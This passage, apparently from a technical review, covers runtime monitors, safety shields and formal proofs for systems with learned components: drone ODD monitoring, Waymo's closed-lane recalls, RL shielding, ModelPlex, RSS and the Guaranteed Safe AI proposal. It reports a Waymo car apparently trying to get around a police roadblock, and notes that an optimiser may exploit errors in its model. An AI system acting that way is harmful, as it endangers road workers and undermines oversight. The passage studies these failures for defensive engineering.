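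How much the switch helps depends on the fallback. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a similar architecture for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. The fallbacks include *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from speed and heading, and stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. An aircraft rolling at walking or cycling speed can stop almost anywhere, but an air taxi on approach has to hover, find another landing site or hand over to a pilot, and it can't hover for long.

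In the drone project, the pilot served as the recovery function. Torens and colleagues had not connected the ODD monitor to the autopilot, so an alarm could only change the information on a screen. The monitor and the network also ran on the same onboard computer. Certification would require independent hardware, because a crash of that computer would disable both.

### Warning margins and rapid switching

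F3269 leaves its users to decide where the thresholds lie and when to switch. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for the recovery action. If the aircraft approaches a limit at speed v, and the pilot or recovery function needs time t to respond, the margin m has to satisfy

$$m \geq v\,t$$

The drone's altitude warnings come 5 metres before each limit. At a climb rate of 1 metre per second, this gives the pilot five seconds, and at 5 metres per second it gives one. Suppose a pilot needs eight seconds at the slower rate. The margins must then be 8 metres at the top and bottom, and only 14 of the ODD's 30 metres are free of warnings. (The exported specification has no warning limits for speed at all, so the alarm for speed comes only after the drone has left the ODD.)

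Rapid switching, or *chattering*, happens when a value fluctuates around a limit. If the drone flies at exactly 50 metres and its altitude reading varies by half a metre, the verdict can change many times a minute. A pilot would see a flickering light, which soon becomes easy to ignore. Chattering is more dangerous when the verdict controls an automatic switch, because the two controllers keep taking over from each other and neither completes its manoeuvre.

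One remedy, which engineers call *hysteresis*, is to use different limits for switching away from the network and switching back. The switch could stop using the network above 50 metres and return to it only below 45. He and colleagues have a similar rule for the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. Once the angle exceeds 10 degrees, the monitor raises an alarm unless the angle falls to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. Some of their other rules ignore an implausible output that lasts less than two seconds, but allow no more than three of these in any 20 seconds.

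These rules reduce false alarms by delaying the alarm, but the aircraft keeps moving during the delay. At the 5 metres per second that He and colleagues allow for taxiing, it covers 10 metres in two seconds. At an airliner's approach speed, it would cover well over 100 metres.

A switch that never returns control to the network cannot chatter, but a single gust that tilts the camera too far would disable the network for the rest of the flight. Torens and colleagues point out that frequent violations make such a system hardly available, unless the fallback does the job nearly as well as the network. If the fallback falls short of that, the designers have to build a more robust network or restrict the operation so that violations become rare.

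### Twelve drone flights

Torens and colleagues tested the drone at Cochstedt airport in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people. The ODD limited altitude to between 20 and 50 metres, speed to 10 metres per second and the camera angle to 10 degrees either way. The drone flew the same waypoints on all twelve flights, and the team deliberately broke the limits on six of them.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Within the three limits? |
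| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, later 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | No |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on the lens | Yes |

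The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They then calculated precision and recall for the detector itself. Precision here is the share of the network's boxes that match a mannequin, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found. A box counted as a match at an overlap of 0.5, whereas Dario and colleagues set 0.7 on the same measure.

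| | All labelled images | Labelled images inside the ODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Across all labelled images, the network therefore missed about 335 of the 684 mannequins and drew roughly 120 boxes that matched no mannequin. Both kinds of error were much less frequent inside the ODD.

The improvement is large, but the flights were a favourable test for the ODD. A person seen from 80 metres covers far fewer pixels than one seen from 40, and a camera tilted by 45 degrees shows people from the side instead of from above, so the network was probably going to perform poorly. No flight broke only one limit, and by a small margin, for example at 55 metres or with a tilt of 15 degrees. (Flight 11 was only 5 metres too low, but it was also well over the speed limit.) The results therefore cannot show whether the limits are in the right place. Perhaps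 the network works equally well up to 60 metres, in which case the monitor rejects good answers. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of flights. With one flight outside the ODD instead of six, the figures for all images would have been closer to those for the images inside it.

Torens and colleagues sorted the images by the recorded flight conditions, so their comparison measures how much the network's accuracy depends on the ODD but not how often the monitor is wrong. They don't report how many of the labelled images were inside the ODD, which makes it hard to judge how precise the figure of 0.87 is.

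The network missed about one mannequin in eight (a recall of 0.87) under the conditions for which the team had designed it. Torens and colleagues consider a missed person the immediately unsafe error, because an automated landing would go ahead. A false detection usually only delays the landing, although an attacker could cause false detections to keep an aircraft from landing anywhere. The network processes up to 15 images per second, so it gets several chances to find the same person. But successive images from a hovering drone are nearly identical, so it may well miss the person in all of them. Checking altitude, speed and angle can't help with these misses, because every value is in range.

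### Tape over the lens

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it met all three limits even though its images were blurred.

The image monitor was more useful here. Three of its four measures, brightness, saturation and *entropy* (roughly, how evenly the image uses the available shades of grey), had similar distributions with and without the tape. The fourth, which measures edges, differed clearly. To calculate it, the program converts the image to grey, applies a filter that responds to sudden changes in brightness, and takes the share of pixels where the response exceeds a fixed value. This share was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 on the other flights, so any threshold between those values would have separated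 the blurred images from the rest without error.

Three layers of tape blur the image strongly, though, and the team examined the recorded images afterwards instead of fixing a threshold in advance. A slightly unfocused lens might give values within the normal range, and a sharp picture of fresh snow could have few edges. The result also depended on measuring the right property, since a monitor that checked only brightness, saturation and entropy would probably have accepted the taped camera.

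He and colleagues studied a similar fault, a speck of dirt or an insect on the lens, in a flight simulator. They placed a black square at different points in the image and used a statistical tool to find where it disrupted the steering network. The square did little harm over much of the image but was risky near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network presumably detects the centreline. Their monitor locates an obstruction with a conventional algorithm and compares it with a map of the sensitive regions. To avoid shutting the network down for every harmless speck, it raises an alarm only if the calculated risk is high and persists.

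The same tool showed that the aircraft reliably stayed within 40 feet of the centreline only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than those in the training data, and afternoon images had the aircraft's shadow in them. An engineer could turn this finding into a simple rule about time of day. Limits found this way partly answer Ryan and McDermid's objection that human descriptions of the environment need not match what a network can handle. But the tool can only vary conditions that somebody has thought of, and engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining. He and colleagues demonstrated the method but did not measure how many faults the finished monitor catches.

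### Conditions that no instrument measures

The altitude check is strong evidence because it doesn't use the camera. If the lens is dirty or the network makes an error, satellite navigation still gives the right height. Many conditions in an ODD have no independent instrument to measure them. Torens, Gupta and colleagues mention cloudiness, an urban environment, and a cobblestone road that a sensor would have to tell apart from concrete. Their drone's wider operating conditions included daylight and good weather, but its ODD monitor measured neither directly.

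Engineers can define some of these concepts with measurements. In a notation that Torens, Gupta and colleagues cite, an engineer can define light rain by a maximum droplet size and rainfall rate. A monitor can apply this definition only if the vehicle has a rain gauge or receives weather data. If the necessary sensor is absent or has failed, the monitor cannot determine whether the vehicle is inside the ODD, and Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot safely use the learned component.

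A monitor usually detects roadworks, fog banks or an unusual vehicle ahead by running another neural network on camera or laser scanner data. As in the closed-world example, the rule "no roadworks" is then only as reliable as that network. The protection is circular, because one learned component checks another, and how much this matters depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose a car meets 1,000 closed lanes and its perception system misses 20. If the ODD monitor uses the same perception system, it misses the same 20. If the monitor has its own detector, which also misses 20 in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both would miss a closure only 0.4 times in 1,000 on average. Real detectors fall between these two cases, because the same darkness, glare or odd arrangement of cones can cause both to fail, especially if they were trained on similar images.

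A road operator's records avoid this circularity because they do not depend on the car's cameras. The records can be out of date when a road crew starts work early or a lane closes after an accident, but these errors are mostly unrelated to glare on a camera lens.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a problem of this general kind in 2026. In the second week of November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the company's recall documents that eight closed-lane incidents had already occurred between October 1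 and November 6. Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision or injury.

Waymo had tried to fix a similar fault five months earlier. It described the earlier events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the May entries to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

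The "and/or" covers two different faults. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, a rule against entering one cannot help as long as it relies on the same recognition. If the car recognises the zone but gives more weight to some other hazard, the fault lies in its response. Better detection would change little in that case, but a switch that overrides the driving software could help.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer example of a faulty response. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected that the lane might be flooded and slowed the car, but did not stop it.

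In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on June 25. The autumn incidents show that these measures were not enough, but the reason is unclear. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, and the explanation for May might not apply to the later cases. It is also unclear whether Waymo treated active closures as outside its ODD or ran a separate monitor for them.

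California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by narrowing the domain. From November 11 it barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all freeways in the state, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later in the month Waymo issued a safety recall for 4,488 vehicles, with the removal of freeway driving as the interim remedy.

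The rule "do not drive on a freeway" is much cruder than "do not enter a closed freeway lane", but it is far easier to check. A car can follow it by using its position and a road map, without recognising traffic cones. However, passengers lose every freeway trip, even when no lane is closed.

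## Safety proofs that rest on assumptions about the environment

A car that stays off the freeway can still drive into a stopped van on a side street. To prevent that, engineers have to restrict what the car does as well as where it drives. One method is to make a statement about the environment the premise of a proof, which has this general form:

$$E \;\wedge\; \big(\forall t:\; C_E(s_t, a_t)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall t:\; s_t \in \text{Safe}$$

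Here E is an assumption about the environment, s_t and a_t are the system's state and action at time t, and C_E is a check that engineers derive from E. In words, if E is true and every action passes the check, the system stays safe. The learned component does not appear in the formula. It can propose any action, and if the action fails the check, a simple program substitutes one that passes.

### Stopping distance on dry and wet roads

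Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its computer takes a reaction time t to apply the brakes, which then slow the car at a rate b. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. The check makes the car brake once the gap shrinks to that distance. If the brakes actually achieve 6 m/s² and the reaction never takes longer than half a second, the car always stops in time, even if a neural network would have driven on.

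On a wet road the same brakes may achieve only 3 m/s², and the car then needs 45 metres. The check still uses the dry-road figure, so it permits a crash:

| Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle if the car reacts at 26.25 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² (dry) | 26.25 m | 0 |
| 3 m/s² (wet) | 45 m | 10.6 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 120 m | 13.7 m/s |

The proof contains no mistake in the second and third rows. Its premise is false there, so it has no bearing on what happens.

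Engineers could assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² everywhere. The car would then need 45 metres of clear road ahead even in dry weather, or have to slow to about 11 m/s when it has only 26.25 metres. An assumption that also covered ice would make the car nearly useless in a city.

This calculation covers one decision, whereas a real controller decides again several times a second. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain how one proof can cover all of these decisions, using a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x, it brakes at rate B and accelerates at rate A, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

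$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for a whole cycle and then braked. At 15 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, the train needs 29.1 metres of free track to pass the test. If it passes, it can still stop before e after the cycle. If it fails, it brakes at once, and it can still stop before e if it could when braking began. So if the train can stop before e at the start, it can still do so after every cycle. A condition that every cycle preserves in this way is an *invariant*, and most of the proofs below depend on one.

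### Assume-guarantee contracts

For a system with several parts, engineers can divide the proof. An *assume-guarantee contract* for a component M states that M ensures a property P as long as everything around it satisfies an assumption A. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this as ⟨A, M, P⟩ and use the simplest rule for combining two components:

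$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P\rangle}$$

If M₁ ensures P under the assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P. For the car, M₁ is the braking software with its check, and P is "no collision". M₂ is everything else, including the road and the distance sensor. A is the assumption that the road allows braking at 6 m/s² and that the sensor is accurate.

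Engineers can often prove the first premise by computer. The second is harder, because nobody can mathematically prove facts about tarmac or about every image a camera might record. Engineers can instead measure the road, restrict the car to places where A is likely to be true, or test whether A holds while the car drives.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its errors can be dangerous, both during training and afterwards, so Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a *shield* between the agent and its environment. Engineers supply a safety specification in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". They also supply an *abstraction*, a coarse list of the ways the environment can respond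 to each action.

A program then treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the agent responds with an action. The program calculates the states from which the agent can avoid danger forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of this set and permits all the others. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance or replace a bad action after the agent has chosen it. The second variant also works with an agent that is already trained.

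Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so an alarm at 99 litres would come too late.

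The shield computation times that Alshiekh and colleagues report are all two seconds or less. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still hitting walls at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In another, an agent played the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations without lowering the score. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments for all of these.

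The shield also stops restricting the agent once the readings contradict the abstraction. In the game, any move by the environment that the abstraction excludes counts as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work where the abstraction is true. If the tank starts leaking 3 litres per second, for example, the shield will permit every action once the readings reveal the mismatch. Engineers would have to add an alarm and a recovery action for this case.

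Tests in simulation often cannot reveal such problems. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) reports a 100% safety rate and calls this "unsurprising since they are correct by construction". The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the shield's model automatically from the grid world in which the agent trains, which saves a lot of work but also makes E true by design.

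### Learning the assumption from data

When nobody has a model of the environment, engineers can estimate one from samples. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to do this. The first treats the observed frequency of each outcome as its true probability. The second puts a confidence interval around each probability and builds a shield that keeps the risk below a threshold for the worst combination of values within the intervals. They set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, every interval contains the true probability.

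They tested both kinds of shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the shields that used observed frequencies often missed the safety threshold. The interval shields met it, though they were overcautious when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to construct a shield. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, but the guarantee comes from the proof and does not depend on these rates.

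Even the intervals rest on an assumption that data cannot justify. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 samples, a 95% interval for its probability still extends to about 0.4%, and more samples lower that bound but never bring it to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. This is a probabilistic version of the problem of open and closed worlds. The samples must also come from the environment in which the agent will act, and in these tests they came from the same simulator the agent acted in.

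Other recent methods prove less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In a simulated city, their method made training considerably safer than the methods they compared it with, and task performance was similar. But the estimate itself comes from a learned component. The guarantee for the deep-learning version of *RECREG* (2026) similarly requires a correctly calibrated model.

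### ModelPlex and the test of the model

A system can also test E while it runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a model that combines the controller's permitted choices with differential equations for the physical motion, and from a proof of its safety that a computer has checked. An algorithm called ModelPlex turns these into two formulas that a program can evaluate during operation. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The *model monitor* tests whether the last movement agrees with the equations. For a car that has accelerated at rate A for t seconds, for example, it requires

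$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + At, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{old}}\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2$$

where v is speed and p is position. (With real sensors, an engineer would have to allow some tolerance.) As long as the model monitor accepts, the agent may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. If it rejects, the proof no longer identifies the safe actions, and the basic algorithm lets the agent choose freely.

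Fulton and Platzer tried this on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After training, they ran the learned controller from 12,848 starting states, having left out those in which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second experiment, they gave each step a 5% chance of shifting the car's relative position by two units, which the model does not allow for. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

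| | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model correct, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Model correct, without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbance, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbance, without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors removed every crash in the first experiment, as the theorem guarantees. The theorem no longer applies when there is a disturbance, but crashes stayed rare, with only 41 at a 50% disturbance rate. However, the car fell too far behind in 96% of cases. The comparison also somewhat favors the monitors, because the learning algorithm was very simple and crashed from four out of five starting states even after its longest training.

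*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) treats a learned controller as another unverified implementation that such monitors can safeguard. Engineers can add the monitors after training, or use them during training so that the agent also learns which actions they reject. The later method in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) omits the model monitor, and so loses its warning that the model is wrong.

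For the braking car, the warning could still come too late. Wet and dry roads both allow gentle braking at 2 m/s², so the car moves the same way on both. The difference appears only when the car brakes hard, and if it first brakes hard 26.25 metres from an obstacle, it can no longer stop in time.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this by starting with several models. The system takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when measurements contradict it. A car with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads would begin with the 45-metre gap. After braking once at 5 m/s², it could discard the wet-road model and shorten the gap to 26.25 metres. One variant of the algorithm favours actions that will rule out models. The guarantee holds only if one of the starting models is correct and, in this example, if the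 road stays dry after the test.

Feng and colleagues estimate bounds instead. In one version of their train model, the actual acceleration depends on the commanded acceleration through two unknown numbers, and repeated noisy measurements narrow the range of both. The check starts with cautious values and becomes more permissive as the bounds tighten. In another version, the slope of the track is unknown, but the model assumes a limit on how quickly it changes, so a measurement at one point stays useful for a short distance. Engineers could hardly assume such a limit for friction, because a dry road can turn icy within a metre.

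### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A road also has other drivers, whose actions no equation predicts. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot prevent adjacent cars from steering into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore aims for the weaker guarantee that an automated car never causes an accident. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), translates the legal duty of care into mathematical rules for driving. RSS uses parameters for reasonable behaviour to define a test that any planned manoeuvre must pass, whatever software planned it.

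They prefer a proof to road tests because the tests would require too much driving. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To demonstrate a rate a thousand times lower, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed parameters. Suppose two cars follow each other at 15 m/s, and the rear one has the reaction time and dry-road brakes from before. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 14.1 metres before it stops, so a gap of 12.2 metres is enough. If the front car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car runs into it at 13 m/s. Whether a careful driver should allow for this is partly a social question, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle the parameter values with regulators. *Algorithmic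 Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that cars moving along a lane will not collide if every car follows the rules. It uses the same theorem prover as Fulton and Platzer, and also derives monitors that compare the model with a driving simulation.

The proof concerns planning and assumes the positions of other cars are known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. If each subsystem fails about three times in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Companies can measure the individual rates with a feasible amount of data. As with the roadworks detectors, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

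### Assumptions about a perception network

The runway detector locates the runway, and conventional software uses its output to choose actions. For systems of this kind, Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse everything except the network and calculate which of the network's outputs would keep the whole system safe.

One example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. A program combines these limits with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to generate the *weakest assumption*, a state machine that accepts every sequence of network outputs that keeps the aircraft safe and rejects all others.

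The network's outputs can satisfy the assumption without being accurate. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is to the left and already turning back to the right. Both estimates are wrong, but the assumption permits the error because the controller still steers straight ahead, as it would with the correct estimates.

With three intervals for the distance from the centreline, the state machine has 7 states, and a laptop generates it in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 intervals, it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to generate. Both are small enough to run as monitors. The full assumption refers to the aircraft's actual position, which may be unavailable on board, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also generate a stricter version that uses only the network's outputs. This works because the modelled aircraft starts on the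 centreline and moves exactly as commanded, so its position can be calculated from the commands. If wind or poor grip moves a real aircraft sideways, the calculated position no longer matches the actual one.

To find how often this monitor would intervene, they estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. The rates they list are high away from the centre. When the aircraft was in the left-hand interval, the network placed it in the middle one 68% of the time. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit. However, the probability that the monitor has aborted the run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The model also ends at the abort, so the recovery action would need its own proof.

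### Errors that a check on actions can stop

Consider a car at 15 m/s with a stopped van 20 metres ahead, and suppose that radar measures both speed and distance correctly. If the driving network commands acceleration, the check blocks it and the car brakes. It makes no difference whether the network made an error on an ordinary scene, had never processed a van of this type, or responded to a sticker that an attacker had put on the van. This is a real advantage over an out-of-distribution detector, which lets in-distribution errors through. (At 20 metres the car will still hit the van, though more slowly. To prevent the crash, the check has to intervene at 26.25 metres.)

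The check gives no protection if the distance comes from a network that fails to detect the van, because the acceleration then passes. If the network detects the van but overestimates the distance by 10 metres, the car hits the van at 11 m/s, slightly faster than in the wet-road example. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists indirect signs of such errors that a running system can look for, such as a disagreement between sensors or between successive images.

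These signs take time to appear. If the system needs five images, taken at ten per second, to notice the van, the reaction time in the proof has to rise from 0.5 to 1 second, and the safe gap grows from 26.25 to 33.75 metres.

For the vision-based landing system, a check would need the aircraft's position, which the runway detector helps to calculate. A check on the flight path could stop a bad command from a learned autopilot, but it could not detect a bad position estimate without another source, such as satellite navigation.

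### Guaranteed safe AI

All these systems perform one narrow task. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same kind of guarantee for AI systems in general. They argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, so developers should have to show with high confidence that systems above certain levels of risk or capability are safe. The proposal has three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

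The world model takes the place of E. It is one equation with two parameters for the braking car, but for an AI system that can send messages, spend money or order laboratory supplies, it would have to cover human behaviour, markets and some biology.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can build such a model. In *Safe AI* (2022), Rueß and Burton describe an *open context* as an environment that engineers cannot specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour under all conditions. City traffic is an example of such an environment.

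Validation is another difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a driving simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. A simulator may correctly predict the accident rate of one driving program, but a new program may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. This objection probably becomes stronger as systems become more capable, because a system that searches for the best plan under a fixed model will tend to find plans that look good because the model is wrong.

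The model does not have to be exact. The water-tank abstraction allows any outflow between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the shield works for every value in that range. A world model could similarly allow for many possible human reactions. But a model that excludes very little leaves few actions that are provably safe, as with the car that always allows for ice. Keeping several candidate models reduces this problem, but only if one of them is right. A model monitor can detect some errors, but it helps only if the evidence appears before the harm is irreversible.

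Alshiekh and colleagues have a more basic answer to complaints about needing a model, which is that if an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, nobody can tell which actions are safe without at least an approximate model. Developers who rely on testing or judgement also make assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets others inspect the assumptions. This is a good argument for writing them down, but a proof based on them is still no more trustworthy than they are.

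In shielding research from 2026, the interval method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues takes up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, in environments the size of Pacman. At 20,000 samples per combination, an environment with a million states and ten actions would require 200 billion samples. Coarser abstractions need far fewer, but someone has to know which details are safe to leave out. Better automated provers would make verification easier but would not reduce the number of observations that the world model needs.

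## Learned detectors of unusual inputs

Nearly every method covered so far needs somebody to describe the environment, whether as a range of altitudes, an ontology or a set of equations. An input anomaly detector uses examples instead, so nobody has to anticipate specific conditions such as low sun or a drag-racing strip. Engineers collect inputs from normal operation, fit a statistical model to them, and program an alarm for new inputs that fit the model badly.

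### A score and a threshold

These detectors differ mainly in how they measure strangeness. A function s converts an input x into a single number, which should be higher for stranger inputs, and the detector raises an alarm if

$$s(x) > \tau$$

Engineers fit s to one set of normal inputs and choose the threshold τ on another, because the inputs used for fitting tend to get unusually low scores. If the second set has 10,000 images and the engineers can tolerate false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, they set τ to the score that 500 of those images exceed.

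This procedure requires no examples of anomalies, which is a big advantage in driving. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* that collecting driving anomalies means risking accidents and that no collection would be complete. But without examples, the procedure can't show whether real anomalies will score above the threshold τ.

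### Simple image properties

The image monitor on the landing drone is about as simple as such a detector can be. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and settled on four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Brightness, for example, is the average grey value of the pixels divided by 255. Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. H is zero for a uniformly grey image and reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common, so the program divides it by 8.

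Each training image has one value for each property. Torens and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to these values. They then set a cut-off at a quantile beyond which there are too few training images to justify trusting the network. A stricter cut-off should remove more of the network's errors, but it also reduces the network's availability.

With four properties there are four chances of a false alarm. If each cut-off rejects 1% of normal images, together they reject up to 4%. Separate cut-offs also miss odd combinations, like the separate ranges for altitude and speed in the flight envelope. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes correlations into account:

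$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the list of property values for one image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, while an image two above on brightness and two below on saturation has a distance of 6.3. Separate cut-offs for brightness and saturation would treat the two images alike.

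These checks are fast, and an engineer can see which property caused an alarm. However, they measure the image as a whole. A person in a carnival costume barely changes the image's average brightness, and even the heavy blur from the taped lens showed up in only one of the four properties.

### Distances between feature vectors

Detecting unfamiliar content takes a richer description of the image. A neural network can convert an image into a *feature vector* or *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that tends to be similar for images with similar content. Engineers can then apply the Mahalanobis distance to these vectors. If the normal data fall into classes, such as cars and trucks, they calculate an average vector μ_c for each class c and use the distance to the nearest one:

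$$s(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where e(x) is the feature vector of x. This works best if each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. A *nearest-neighbour* detector does without that assumption. It stores the normal vectors e_1, …, e_N and scores a new input by its similarity to the closest one:

$$s(x) = -\max_{i}\; \cos\big(e(x),\, e_i\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, so an exact match has the lowest possible score of −1. The price is a large database that the program has to search for every image. (If the vectors come from the protected network itself, the detector becomes a model monitor, and retraining the network changes its verdicts.)

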